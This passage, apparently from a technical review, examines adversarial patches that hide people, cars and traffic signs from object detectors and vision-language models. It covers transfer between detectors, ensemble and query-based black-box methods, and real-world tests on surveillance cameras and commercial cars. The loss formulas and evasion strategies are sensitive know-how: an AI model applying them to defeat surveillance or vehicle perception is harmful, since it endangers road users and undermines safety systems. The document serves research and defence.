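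Bagley and colleagues tried to control these conditions more closely. They showed their superpixel patches, made of small single-colour areas, on a digital screen in front of life-sized cardboard cut-outs of six celebrities, so they could change the patch without moving anything else. They varied the distance from 2 to 9 metres, the horizontal angle by up to 45 degrees each way and the vertical angle by up to 20 degrees. For each frame, they recorded the detector's highest score and compared it with the scores for a black screen and random noise.

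Their patches lowered the detector's score more than Thys and colleagues' patch did at most distances and angles. All the patches tended to become less effective with distance. The detector's scores fell with distance even without a patch, so a low score at 9 metres may not be due to the attack.

The scores were surprisingly erratic. They jumped at some distances, and a patch could do well at a steep angle after doing badly at a moderate one. Bagley and colleagues suspect that the room's lighting and losses in the camera contributed. Judging a patch from a few photographs is therefore risky, because a small change of position may give a very different result.

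A cardboard figure in front of a screen is also easier to hide than a person in a printed shirt, because the figure doesn't move, the patch doesn't crease, and no printer changes the patch's colours. When Bagley and colleagues tested real people in more difficult poses and positions, both their patch and the one by Thys and colleagues usually failed when the person turned or the patch was off-centre.

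### Cars seen from above

A car's roof is rigid and an overhead camera sees it from roughly the same side each time, which avoids some of the problems with patches on clothing. But the camera is much further away. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* compares patches on the roof with long strips on the ground around the car. The attacks targeted YOLOv3, and some of the patches were also trained with simulated rain, snow, fog and changes in lighting.

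The digital tests measured the average fall in the objectness score and the mean AP (mAP):

| Patch | Fall in objectness | mAP |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 56.22 |
| Roof | 72.59% | 5.98 |
| Roof, with simulated weather | 53.76% | 4.10 |
| Around the car | 85.51% | 7.46 |
| Around the car, with simulated weather | 79.37% | 4.93 |
| Random pattern on the roof | 29.06% | 20.01 |
| Random pattern around the car | 20.65% | 27.28 |

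The paper concludes that strips around the car work best in digital tests and that simulating weather doesn't help. Both conclusions are based on how much the patches lower objectness scores. Measured by mAP, the roof patch is slightly stronger than the strips, and simulating weather makes both more effective. Since mAP is closer to what the detector reports, the case against simulating weather is weak.

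The physical tests used a roof patch about 1.2 metres long and strips 3.2 metres long, filmed from a building at about 40 metres and from a drone at about 60 metres. On the street, the roof patch lowered the average objectness score by 66% to 80% compared with frames without a patch, which is close to the digital result for the roof. Strips around the car lowered it by only 57% in one case and 25% in another.

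The paper's explanation is that strips on the ground only work if they are in the right place relative to the car, while a roof patch moves with the car and stays visible. This makes sense, but the evidence is limited. The street tests of the strips cover only stationary cars in sunlight, and the physical results include no random pattern for comparison. The roof patch was also less reliable in a car park, where the score in one case was still 75% of its normal level. The caption of the physical results table also cites a 2022 study by Du and colleagues, so the measurements may come from that study.

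Light sometimes affected the roof patches. For one car on the street, the score was about 25% of its normal level in both sun and shade. For another, it was 29% in the sun and 20% in the shade, which fits Zheng and colleagues' finding that patches are weaker in bright light.

### Public demonstrations in August 2026

Bill Swearingen, who works in cybersecurity, tested a patterned car on a Flock surveillance camera during the Def Con security conference and said the test proved the pattern effective, according to TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026). Centrum.cz's *Vzor vytištěný na fólii ošálí AI v dopravních kamerách* reports that the project had published no independent audit, raw logs or complete video of the test. The project's published scores came from digital tests with simulated printing and full access to the models, according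 to Assodigitale's *A Def Con un pattern inganna le telecamere Flock*. The best result on a detector taken from a real camera was 148 misses in 240 trials.

The Berlin artist Simon Weckert made a similar claim about a patterned shirt. In *This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras*, Koebler (2026) describes watching the shirt in action. PetaPixel's *This Hawaiian Shirt Tricks AI Surveillance Cameras Into Thinking You're Not Human* reports that Weckert tested it on an open-source YOLO model, but gives no success rate.

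## Does a patch made for one detector work on others?

An attacker trying to get past a particular camera usually doesn't know which detector it uses. The operator may run a downloaded model, a retrained version of one or something built in-house, and a passer-by cannot inspect any of them. How serious the threat is therefore depends largely on whether a patch made for one detector works on others. White-box results, including those Liang and colleagues report for some of the newest models, show what an attacker could do with a copy of the operator's model.

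Without that copy, the attacker has to rely on transfer or, if the system returns confidence scores, on adjusting the patch according to them.

### Patches from YOLO and from Faster R-CNN

Wu and colleagues made patches for several detectors using COCO photographs and tried each patch on all the others. Two of the detectors, R50-C4 and R50-FPN, are versions of Faster R-CNN, and R50-FPN looks for objects at several scales. The average precision (AP) for people was:

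| Patch made for | R50-C4 | R50-FPN | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 78.7 | 82.2 | 63.6 | 81.6 |
| R50-C4 | 24.5 | 31.4 | 37.9 | 57.6 |
| R50-FPN | 20.9 | 23.5 | 22.6 | 40.2 |
| YOLOv2 | 21.1 | 21.5 | 10.7 | 18.1 |
| YOLOv3 | 28.3 | 31.5 | 20.0 | 17.8 |
| YOLOv2, YOLOv3 and a retrained R50-FPN | 21.1 | 24.2 | 13.4 | 29.8 |

The YOLOv2 patch cut R50-FPN's AP from 82.2 to 21.5, slightly lower than R50-FPN's own patch did. The R50 patches transferred less well to YOLOv3. Its AP was 40.2 with the R50-FPN patch and 57.6 with the R50-C4 patch, which is only 8 points lower than with a plain grey patch.

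Wu and colleagues conclude that YOLO patches transfer to Faster R-CNN but that the reverse works poorly. This may be due more to their particular patches than to the two designs. If a patch made for another model beats R50-FPN's own, the optimiser probably didn't find a very good patch for R50-FPN. Huang and colleagues later got the opposite result using Thys and colleagues' method on the INRIA photographs. Of eight patches, each made for a different detector, the Faster R-CNN patch transferred best. It lowered the other seven detectors to an average AP of 26.75, on a scale where each starts at 100. The corresponding averages were 36.46 for the YOLOv2 patch and 57.19 for the YOLOv3 patch.

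An operator might also use a familiar design with new weights. Wu and colleagues retrained their detectors from scratch and say that all the patches transferred well to the retrained versions. The YOLOv2 patch did, leaving the retrained YOLOv2 with an AP of 7.5. But the YOLOv3 patch left the retrained YOLOv3 at 36.1, twice the original detector's AP under the same patch. On the original YOLOv3, the patch lowered AP by 48 points more than a grey patch did, and on the retrained version by only 21 points more.

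The patches also lowered AP on detectors with other feature extractors and on detectors trained on PASCAL VOC instead of COCO. The VOC detectors were easier to fool than those trained on COCO, so transfer doesn't require the two models to share training data. Transfer was less reliable with printed patches. A poster optimised on INRIA worked very well against YOLOv2 but transferred less well than the one optimised on COCO.

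### Optimising against several detectors

An obvious remedy is to optimise one patch against several detectors, known as an ensemble. Wu and colleagues took their squared hinge loss, which penalises every box with a raw score above −1, and added it up over the detectors:

L_ens = E [ Σ over detectors j, Σ over boxes i of max(s_i⁽ʲ⁾ + 1, 0)² ]

Here s_i⁽ʲ⁾ is the raw score that detector j gives to box i. On COCO, none of the three ensemble patches beat the YOLOv2 patch. Averaged over eight victim detectors, including the retrained ones, AP was 18.1 with the YOLOv2 patch and between 21.2 and 23.7 with the ensemble patches. The last row of the table is especially odd, because that ensemble included YOLOv3 and still did worse against it than the patch made for YOLOv2 alone. All three ensemble patches did beat the YOLOv3 patch, which averaged 25.7, so the YOLOv2 patch was unusually good and YOLO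 patches don't beat ensembles in general.

The ensemble patches were the strongest on VOC and INRIA. But the detectors attacked there were R50-C4 and R50-FPN, and every ensemble contained some version of R50-FPN, so this was not a clean test on detectors the patches had not been trained on.

Adding the detectors' losses without weighting them may be part of the problem. If each box with a raw score of 1 adds 2² = 4 to the loss, a detector with 200 such boxes adds 800 and one with 20 adds only 80. The optimiser then works mostly on the first detector, although both still detect the person.

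AdvAD, the attack in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, gives each detector a weight that changes during the optimisation. The total loss is a weighted sum, so its gradient with respect to a detector's weight is simply that detector's loss, Lₘ. AdvAD moves each weight against this gradient:

αₘ ← αₘ − η Lₘ, then rescale the weights

If two detectors start with weights of 0.5 and have losses of 0.8 and 0.2, a step η of 0.1 changes the weights to 0.42 and 0.48, or about 0.47 and 0.53 after rescaling. This stops a detector with a large loss from dominating, but it also gives less weight to the detector that the patch is failing to fool. DOEPatch, an earlier ensemble attack, uses a min–max scheme that gives that detector more weight. The choice hardly seems to matter for AdvAD, since removing the changing weights weakened it by less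 than half a point of mean AP (mAP) on each detector.

AdvAD's patch came from YOLOv5, Faster R-CNN and the INRIA pedestrians. These are the mAP results on COCO, where SSD is another one-stage detector:

| Patch | Detectors used to make it | YOLOv5 | Faster R-CNN | SSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thys and colleagues | YOLOv5 | 25.24 | 33.57 | 37.47 |
| T-SEA | YOLOv5 | 28.22 | 34.41 | 40.06 |
| AdvAD | YOLOv5, Faster R-CNN | 23.61 | 29.27 | 32.08 |
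| AdvAD variant | YOLOv5, SSD | 33.09 | 33.87 | 21.00 |

SSD is the only detector in the main comparison that AdvAD did not use. On SSD, AdvAD beats Thys and colleagues' patch by about 5 points on COCO and 2.5 on VOC, a modest gain. The AdvAD variant made with SSD did no better on Faster R-CNN than Thys and colleagues' patch, which used only YOLOv5. Making a patch with a second detector can therefore help, but it may not help against the detector that the operator uses.

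There is little evidence about driving. AdvAD shows example pictures of patches on trucks in a driving simulator and of printed patches on real vehicles, but gives no success rates.

### T-SEA: many versions of one detector

Collecting several suitable detectors takes work, so Huang and colleagues designed T-SEA to need only one. They compare optimising a patch to training a model. A model trained on too few examples learns their quirks and fails on new ones, which is called overfitting. A patch can overfit to its photographs, and also to the detector. They start from a standard result in learning theory:

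error on new cases ≤ error in training + √[ (log c + log(1/σ)) / N ]

N is the number of training examples, c measures the complexity of whatever is being fitted, and the bound holds with probability 1 − σ. For a patch, each example is a photograph paired with a detector. T-SEA tries to increase N by varying both, and to reduce c by restricting the patch. The bound motivates these choices more than it proves they work, because altered copies of one detector are not a fair sample of the detectors people use.

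The photographs vary through small crops, rotations and colour changes. To vary the detector, T-SEA uses a technique called ShakeDrop. Many networks contain residual blocks, which add a correction F(z) to their input z. ShakeDrop changes the output to

z + (β + α − βα) F(z)

where β is 0 or 1 with equal probability and α is a random number between 0 and 2. If β is 1, the factor is 1 + α − α = 1 and the block works normally. If β is 0, the factor is α, so the correction may almost vanish or nearly double. Finally, in 90% of cases, T-SEA covers part of the patch with a grey square 40% as wide as the patch. The pattern then cannot rely on any one spot.

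Huang and colleagues tested the three changes on a patch made for YOLOv5:

| Version | AP on YOLOv5 | Average AP on seven other detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 13.39 | 48.25 |
| Varied photographs | 18.47 | 42.42 |
| Varied detector | 12.54 | 39.40 |
| Partly covered patch | 6.80 | 32.54 |
| All three | 1.37 | 19.59 |

All three variations improved transfer, and covering part of the patch helped most. But simpler changes to the training may account for much of the improvement. Huang and colleagues' adjustments to the step-size schedule and patch size had already lowered the YOLOv2 patch's average on other detectors by about 20 points. The three variations lowered it by only another 7, to 9.16. The two effects can't be separated in the YOLOv5 table, because its baseline is supposed to include the adjustments but has exactly the same figures as Thys and colleagues' unadjusted method.

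New photographs weakened the T-SEA patch more than new detectors did. On YOLOv5, the detector it was trained on, the patch reduced AP to 1.37 on INRIA, but only to 37.28 on COCO and 38.71 on security-camera footage. The average AP on COCO across the other detectors was 38.87, so knowing the operator's model gave an attacker almost no advantage there. An attacker may need to know what the camera's pictures look like as much as which model processes them.

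*AdvSerial* ran a harsher test, putting patches that earlier teams had released for YOLOv2 on computer-rendered clothes and viewing them from the height of a roadside camera. T-SEA's patch hid people from YOLOv2 in 46% of cases and from Faster R-CNN in 23%. Thys and colleagues' patch did slightly better on both, at 53% and 26%, so T-SEA's large advantage on INRIA disappeared. Against small versions of YOLOv8, YOLOv10 and YOLOv12, six of the seven earlier patches left recall at 92% or higher.

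The comparison comes from a paper proposing a competing attack, and most of the older patches were not meant for views from above. The newer attack lowered recall to 64% on YOLOv8 and 67% on YOLOv10, but only to 92% on YOLOv12. Its results on Faster R-CNN are hard to interpret because the main comparison gives a success rate of 79% for its YOLOv2 patch, while the section on transfer gives a maximum of 30% for patches made for YOLO models.

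### Better transfer in the 2026 pedestrian tests?

Yan and colleagues report much stronger transfer with a loss that targets confidence, box position and non-maximum suppression. They made a patch for each of eight detectors, including YOLOv8 and YOLOv9, and tried every patch on all eight.

Their table has a labelling problem. According to its headings, the columns show which detector each patch was made for, but the text says that the columns are the victims. The headings would imply that the YOLOv2 patch cut every detector's AP on INRIA to 1.15 or less, Faster R-CNN's included. The text's version is more believable, because it makes Faster R-CNN the hardest to fool, which fits the paper's other comparisons. On that reading, the INRIA results for three of the victims were:

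| Victim | AP with its own patch | AP with patches made for other detectors |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8 | 7.42 | 12.35 to 20.67 |
| YOLOv9 | 6.95 | 14.83 to 25.68 |
| Faster R-CNN | 28.40 | 32.21 to 44.25 |

Some of the figures remain strange. The YOLOv4 patch lowers YOLOv2's AP to 0.08, while YOLOv2's own patch lowers it to 0.89. According to the text, the attack generally works better on INRIA than on COCO, but Faster R-CNN's own patch lowers its AP to 8.31 on COCO and only to 28.40 on INRIA. The tables also don't include a grey patch. The results suggest that patches can transfer to YOLOv8 and YOLOv9 when pasted flat onto ordinary photographs, but the exact size of the effect is doubtful. The difference between flat patches and cloth seen from above probably explains much of the contrast with AdvSerial's tests on YOLOv8.

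Yan and colleagues say their attacker can observe only the detector's output. But their method needs gradients, so it is a white-box attack on one model followed by transfer to others.

*Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) reports more moderate transfer for camouflage that divides a surface into coloured cells. The optimised camouflage lowered AP by about 37% on average compared with reference patterns across several YOLO versions, which all belong to one family of models. In *PADetBench* (2024), a benchmark of physical attacks on detectors, some transformer-based detectors resisted well, and high accuracy on ordinary pictures did not guarantee resistance.

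### Estimating gradients from scores

If a system returns confidence scores, an attacker can do without a substitute model. The usual approach is to make small random changes to the patch, see how the scores respond, and combine the changes that helped. One version, natural evolution strategies (NES), updates the patch θ like this:

θ ← θ + (η / M) Σ r̃ᵢ εᵢ

Each εᵢ is a random change to the patch's pixels, M is the number of changes tried, and η is the step size. The reward r̃ᵢ is positive if the change lowered the detector's score by more than average, and negative if it lowered the score by less. Suppose the attacker brightens one pixel and the person's score falls by 0.05, then darkens it instead and the score falls by 0.01. The rewards become +1 and −1. The changes are also +1 and −1, so both products are positive and the update makes the pixel brighter. In a real patch, thousands of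 pixels change at once, so each estimate is noisy and the attack needs many queries.

In *Patch of Invisibility*, Lapid, Mizrahi and Sipper (2023) narrowed the search by adjusting an image generator's latent vector instead of the patch's pixels, a method Hu and colleagues had used with full access to the detector. The resulting universal patch cut AP from 100 to 23.2 on a small version of YOLOv3 and from 94.0 to 28.6 on a small YOLOv5. On a lightweight DETR, a transformer-based detector, AP fell only from 95.4 to 57.3. These results are from the best of eight settings for each detector. An NES search over the pixels did far worse with the same budget and only lowered AP on the small YOLOv3 to 77.7.

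That budget was 110,000 queries, or 110 candidate patches in each of 1,000 rounds. The method scores each candidate by its average effect over a set of photographs, so the total is many times larger if each photograph counts as a query.

### PatchBandit's query budget

PatchBandit, the attack in *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection*, needs far fewer queries because it makes a new patch for each picture. It chooses the patch's position and size as well as its pixels.

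The attack divides the picture into a grid and describes each position by a few features, such as how close it is to an object and how much texture it contains. It estimates how useful each feature is and tracks the uncertainty of that estimate. In each round, it randomly draws a plausible usefulness value for each feature and picks the position that scores best with those values. This method, called Thompson sampling, tries uncertain positions at first and settles on good ones as results come in. An NES step then updates the pixels. The patch starts small and grows only when progress stalls, and the attack stops when it runs out of queries.

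The paper calls its test for success strict suppression. In a picture without random rotations or lighting changes, the score of the class that the detector was originally most confident about must fall by at least 0.25, to 0.10 or below.

| Detector | Strict suppression | Median patch area, share of picture |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 77.5% | 8.32% |
| Faster R-CNN | 89.7% | 0.92% |
| YOLOS (transformer) | 59.1% | 8.32% |

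These rates count an attack as a success if the original class disappears, even when the detector gives the object another label, so they don't measure how often the patch hides the object. In one of the paper's examples, the detector labels a boat correctly with a score of 0.91 before the attack and calls it a cat with a score of 0.92 afterward. The paper's tables compare versions of the attack with one another and not with a plain patch, so part of the success may come from covering the object.

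The number of queries PatchBandit needs is also uncertain. One table gives medians of 1,079 for YOLOv5 and 177 for Faster R-CNN, while another gives 49 and 8 for the same settings. The larger figures are both about 22 times the smaller ones, perhaps because the smaller ones count rounds and the larger ones count every image submitted. The paper uses the 49 to claim that PatchBandit needs over a thousand times fewer queries than Lapid and colleagues' method. With 1,079, the ratio is about 100. The comparison is also limited because Lapid and colleagues' patch works across many photographs, while PatchBandit has to start again for each one.

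PatchBandit's position features use the correct boxes for the objects, which an attacker would have to supply. These boxes do not seem to give it a major advantage, because a version that did not use the features succeeded in 78.9% of pictures on YOLOv5.

The reported physical evidence is four photographs of bottles with a printed patch. YOLOv5 labelled the original bottle a chair in one photograph and a television monitor in another. It still recognised two new bottles, with scores of 0.41 and 0.81, but drew the boxes in the wrong place.

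### Who can see the scores?

Online image-recognition services often return scores. *SoK* (2023), a review of black-box attacks, distinguishes services that return only a label, those that return scores for the few most likely labels, and those that return scores for all labels. It considers the second kind the closest match to most real services. A partial list is not ideal for PatchBandit, because once the target class drops off the list, the attacker can no longer tell whether a change helped.

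Attackers can still use partial scores. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) attacked Google's Cloud Vision service, which returned a varying number of labels with scores that did not seem to be probabilities. The attack altered a picture of skiers until the service labelled it a dog. In *Simple Transparent Adversarial Examples* (2021), transparent overlays evaded object detection in 52% of 50 test images on Microsoft's Azure service and 36% on Google's, typically after three to five queries. Both attacks altered digital files rather than using patches, but they show that commercial services can return enough information to guide an attack.

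A person walking past a surveillance camera, by contrast, gets no scores back and often can't tell whether it detected them. An attacker could buy the same camera and experiment at home, but would still need to get scores out of it and hope that the operator had installed the same software. Lapid and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may not always have access to the scores their method needs. Huang and colleagues add that repeated queries can reveal the attack, so they prefer transfer.

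### Tests on commercial cars

Most of the detectors in these experiments are public models with standard weights. Lapid and colleagues argue that small detectors like theirs are common on cameras and other devices with limited computing power, which makes them reasonable stand-ins for detectors in products. But a product may also use retrained weights, its own image processing and software that combines results over time. AdvSerial's physical tests used a Hikvision surveillance camera, but they attacked standard research detectors rather than a complete commercial system.

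A patch's effect can depend heavily on the software around the detector. In AdvSerial's tracking tests, the attack raised the failure rate of DeepSORT, a tracker that depends on a detector, from 8% to 57%. The failure rate of SiamRPN++, which follows a person by matching their appearance and doesn't need a detector once it has started, rose only from 5% to 6%.

The best evidence from commercial products concerns traffic signs. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* tested three published hiding attacks on four car models from 2023 and 2024, using patches optimised on a substitute model, either YOLOv5 or Faster R-CNN. Of 30 combinations of attack, substitute model, sign and car, 28 failed in all three runs. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average transfer success rate of 51.6% in the original papers.

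The other two combinations, both targeting stop sign detection in the same car, worked every time. One used Eykholt and colleagues' method, which had transferred 18.9% of the time in its original tests. The attack with the best published transfer rate, 89.8%, failed on every car. Success on research models therefore poorly predicted which cars an attack would fool.

Part of the reason may be that three of the four cars store the signs they detect. After detecting a sign for one second, they still acted on it a minute later, and discarded it only once they had driven past its position. A hiding attack on such a car has to keep the sign hidden the whole time the car could detect it. When the researchers took this memory into account, the success rates of some attacks fell from a published figure of roughly 50% to 90% to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker had full access to the model.

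Memory can't explain all the failures, though. All six patches tried on the one car without sign memory failed, and the car that two patches fooled has it.

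## Are current detectors and vision-language models harder to fool?

Researchers made many of the best-known patches to fool YOLOv2, which dates from 2016. Since then, many detectors have dropped objectness scores, and some have dropped non-maximum suppression (NMS). Some detectors now look for whatever a text prompt names, and some language models output box positions as text.

Patterns made for older detectors seem to do little against current models. In October 2026, Liang and colleagues compared six detectors and five vision-language models, partly on photographs of people wearing shirts with patterns optimised against older detectors. On the 41 shirt photographs in the test set, all six detectors found everyone, and each vision-language model found at least 39 people. New patches were far more effective. The one designed for YOLO11s, a small detector from 2024, caused it to miss 78.3%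 of the people it could still find behind a plain grey square.

### Detectors without objectness scores or NMS

DETR and its descendants don't need NMS, because they learn not to produce duplicate boxes. They have a fixed set of queries that each output one box with a class. During training, an algorithm pairs every real object with exactly one query, and the other queries learn to output "no object". Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) point out in *Corrupting Attention* that this leaves an attacker with no dense map of objectness scores to lower and no NMS to disrupt.

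The queries still have class scores, which an attacker can lower. Lovisotto and colleagues attacked DETR by optimising a patch to make the queries output the background class, so that the detector would miss objects.

Some recent YOLO versions avoid NMS by having two output heads. One learns to give several boxes for each object, as in older versions, which provides plenty of feedback during training. The other learns to give only one. According to *Ultralytics YOLO26*, the second head runs after training, although operators can choose the first if accuracy matters more than speed.

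The attack needs surprisingly few changes to deal with all this. Bayer, Münch and colleagues (2024), in *Network transferability of adversarial patches in real-time object detection*, used Thys and colleagues' procedure to make ten patches for each of 28 detectors. They changed the part of the loss that measures detection to suit each design:

| Detector | What the patch lowers |
|---|---|
| YOLOv7 | The highest objectness score |
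| YOLOv8, YOLOv9, YOLO-NAS, RT-DETR | The highest class score |
| YOLOv10 | The highest class score from each of its two heads, added together |

Lowering the class score worked badly on YOLOv2, whose class probabilities add up to one. This should be less of a problem for detectors such as YOLOv8, which convert each class's raw score to a probability separately, so all the probabilities can be low at once.

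Bayer and colleagues found that the larger YOLOv9 and YOLOv10 models resisted patches from other designs best. But a newer version number is a poor guide to robustness. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* put patterns optimised for one YOLOv10 model on the clothes of computer-rendered people. Average precision (AP), on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.18 on YOLOv9e and by 0.50 on YOLOv9s, two sizes of the same version. It fell by only 0.27 on the small YOLOv12n, but the smallest models' AP was lower than that of larger ones even with unoptimised patterns, so it had less room to fall.

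### Detectors that match regions to words

An ordinary detector can detect only a fixed list of classes. An open-vocabulary detector takes a text prompt, such as "person" or "red suitcase", and detects objects that match it. *Backdoor Attacks on Open Vocabulary Object Detectors via Multi-Modal Prompt Tuning* (2025) describes how this works in Grounding DINO, a detector from the DETR family. One network extracts features from the image and another extracts features from the prompt. Further layers combine the two sets of features and propose boxes. Training makes the features of an object similar to those of the words that describe it.

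The confidence score therefore measures how similar a region is to a word. To hide a person, the patch has to make every region on that person a poor match for "person". YOLO-World also matches regions to text, but it is built on a YOLO detector, unlike Grounding DINO.

### Models that write the box as text

A vision-language model is a language model that accepts images as well as text. When asked to locate a person, it writes the coordinates of a box. *Towards Visual Text Grounding of Multimodal Large Language Model* (2025) describes this output as a sequence of tokens, the small units of text that a language model writes one at a time. The answer doesn't include a confidence score, so the operator can't set a threshold.

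Liang and colleagues found two output formats among their five models. InternVL3-2B and PaliGemma 2-3B use one in which each box begins with a special token, which they call a gating token because there is no box without it. Suppose a patch lowers this token's probability from 0.95 to 0.40 for a photograph of a person, and the token that ends the answer now has a probability of 0.55. A model that always picks the most likely token will then end its answer without writing a box.

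Qwen3-VL-2B, LFM2.5-VL-3B and MiniCPM-V 4.6 have no gating token. They write coordinates as ordinary text whether or not the person is visible. Lowering the probability of one digit only makes another digit more likely, so the answer still contains a box.

### Eleven models in one test

Liang and colleagues made one patch for each model, with full access to its weights. The part of the loss that suppresses the detection, Lₛ, depends on the type of output:

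- for an ordinary detector, Lₛ = max over boxes k of zₖ, where zₖ is the confidence that box k contains a person
- for an open-vocabulary detector, Lₛ = max over regions k of sim(rₖ, t), the similarity between region rₖ and the text "person", t
- for a vision-language model, Lₛ = log p(b | q), the log probability that the model begins the target's box with token b when given prompt q

They added the usual terms for printable colours and smoothness, each with a weight of 0.01. The 1,324 training images each showed exactly one person; 622 came from COCO, 539 from PASCAL VOC and 163 from the set of adversarial shirts. The patch was 160 by 160 pixels, and they pasted it on the middle of the person, scaled to half the shorter side of the person's box. During the optimisation they rotated it by up to 20 degrees each way and varied its brightness by up to 10%.

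The patches made for detectors came out as fine, busy patterns, while those made for vision-language models contained shapes that look like writing.

The test used 331 other images from the same three sources. The table gives the conditional attack success rate (cASR), which counts only images where the model finds the person under a grey patch, and divides it by what the model output instead of a correct box:

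| Model | What decides whether there is a box | cASR | No box | Box on the patch | Box elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11s | Confidence score | 78.3% | 72.8% | 0.0% | 5.5% |
| YOLO26s | Confidence score | 65.3% | 62.2% | 0.0% | 3.1% |
| RT-DETRv2 | Confidence score | 61.9% | 53.5% | 0.0% | 8.4% |
| YOLO-World | Match with text | 18.2% | 15.6% | 0.7% | 1.8% |
| Grounding DINO (tiny) | Match with text | 63.6% | 49.4% | 3.4% | 10.8% |
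| Grounding DINO (base) | Match with text | 54.9% | 29.9% | 10.7% | 14.3% |
| InternVL3-2B | Gating token | 57.7% | 56.7% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| PaliGemma 2-3B | Gating token | 55.2% | 53.4% | 0.0% | 1.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | Nothing, always writes one | 20.1% | 0.0% | 1.5% | 18.7% |
| LFM2.5-VL-3B | Nothing, always writes one | 14.3% | 0.0% | 5.2% | 9.1% |
| MiniCPM-V 4.6 | Nothing, nearly always writes one | 9.2% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 8.1% |

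The rates range from 18.2% to 78.3% for detectors and from 9.2% to 57.7% for vision-language models. Because these ranges overlap so much, Liang and colleagues conclude that vulnerability depends more on the individual model than on its family. Replacing a detector with a vision-language model could therefore leave a system just as vulnerable.

That broad conclusion seems right, but the exact ranking is less certain. With only one patch per model, a low rate may mean that the model is robust or that the optimisation was unlucky. The vision-language models also received smaller images than the detectors, 448 by 448 pixels against 640 by 640, so their patches covered fewer pixels. The overall rates include the 41 shirt photographs, on which the new patches fooled YOLO11s, YOLO26s and InternVL3-2B every time. YOLO26s's rate was 66.1% on the COCO photographs alone and 50.5% on PASCAL VOC.

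The open-vocabulary detectors' ranking also depends on the threshold. For the base version of Grounding DINO, lowering the threshold from 0.3 to 0.1 cuts cASR from 54.9% to 3.6%, and raising it to 0.4 increases cASR to 77.4%. YOLO-World's cASR changes much less, from 11.1% at 0.1 to 23.1% at 0.4. Both detectors match regions to text, so this alone can't explain why YOLO-World resisted so well.

YOLO26s did better against patches than YOLO11s, which is the same size and which it builds on. Unlike YOLO11s, YOLO26s can run without NMS. A detector that gives each person a single high-scoring box might seem easier to attack, because there are fewer boxes to suppress. But YOLO26's designers also changed the training, so we can't attribute its better result to the missing NMS.

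### Why some models misplace the box

The last three columns of the table are omissions, substitutions and displacements, in that order. A box counts as being on the patch if its intersection over union (IoU) with the patch is at least 0.5.

A model can omit a box only if it has some way to withhold one. Detectors use a threshold for this, and InternVL3-2B and PaliGemma 2-3B use the gating token. In each case, the attacker can remove the box by lowering one number far enough. This fits the results well, since these models fail mostly by omission. For the ordinary detectors, some of the omissions may be people who were detected but given another label, because Liang and colleagues count only "person" boxes.

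If a model always outputs a box, the attacker can't remove the box and has to move it far enough to count as a failure. A box that keeps its size and shifts sideways by a fraction d of its width has an IoU of (1 − d) / (1 + d) with the correct box. The shift must be more than a third of the width to bring the IoU below 0.5, but just over 5% brings it below 0.9. This helps to explain why Qwen3-VL-2B failed almost every time at the 0.9 threshold, while InternVL3-2B's failure rate only rose from 57.7% to 62.8%.

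The low rates for these three models are therefore weak evidence of robustness. The loss lowers the probability of the correct box but doesn't reward any particular wrong one. An attacker who optimised the patch to move the box elsewhere might do considerably better. Liang and colleagues tested only suppression and left other objectives to future work.

MiniCPM-V 4.6's first place also depends on how the user words the request, so an operator could hardly rely on the ranking. With the prompt used to make the patch, "Locate the person" followed by formatting instructions, its cASR was 9.2%. Three other wordings gave 19.7%, 30.1% and 42.7%, although the patch was not optimised for them. LFM2.5-VL-3B's rate instead fell from 14.3% to between 1.3% and 2.3%. For PaliGemma 2-3B, replacing "people" with "persons" lowered the rate from 55.2% to 39.2%.

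Liang and colleagues consider substitution and displacement more dangerous than omission, because a system that receives no box can detect the failure, while a misplaced box looks like a correct one. Substitution can also distort estimates based on the box. If a person's box should be 300 pixels tall but the detector boxes only a 50-pixel patch, a robot that estimates distance from box height would place the person six times too far away.

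This is a good argument for a robot that needs the position of someone in front of it, but a much weaker one for a surveillance camera. The camera's detector usually outputs no box because nobody is there, so a missed person looks the same as an empty street. A misplaced box would at least set off the alarm, but a model that outputs a box even when the street is empty would set it off all the time. It could not replace the detector without a separate check that someone is present.

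### The same patches on street scenes

Liang and colleagues also tested the patches on 999 daytime images from the Waymo Open Dataset, taken from a moving vehicle and again each showing one person. None of the patches had been made with images from this dataset.

| Model | Found without a patch | cASR | No box | Box on the patch | Box elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11s | 74.5% | 86.1% | 81.5% | 0.0% | 4.6% |
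| YOLO26s | 75.5% | 38.7% | 31.0% | 0.0% | 7.6% |
| RT-DETRv2 | 65.8% | 80.4% | 61.2% | 0.5% | 18.7% |
| YOLO-World | 75.2% | 25.3% | 22.4% | 0.3% | 2.6% |
| Grounding DINO (tiny) | 89.8% | 62.1% | 8.8% | 16.6% | 36.7% |
| Grounding DINO (base) | 90.7% | 40.2% | 1.4% | 18.0% | 20.9% |
| InternVL3-2B | 27.6% | 35.4% | 4.6% | 1.3% | 29.5% |
| PaliGemma 2-3B | 86.7% | 15.4% | 8.9% | 0.1% | 6.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 90.3% | 39.7% | 0.0% | 0.9% | 38.8% |
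| LFM2.5-VL-3B | 87.8% | 5.8% | 0.0% | 1.1% | 4.7% |
| MiniCPM-V 4.6 | 51.1% | 9.6% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 9.3% |

The patches became stronger against some models and weaker against others. YOLO11s and RT-DETRv2 missed more people than before, while PaliGemma 2-3B's miss rate fell from 55.2% to 15.4%. The gap between the miss rates of YOLO11s and YOLO26s widened from 13 to 47 percentage points.

The type of failure also changed. Both versions of Grounding DINO and InternVL3-2B had mostly failed by missing objects, but on the street scenes they usually put a box in the wrong place. Liang and colleagues consider this less safe because the failures are harder to notice.

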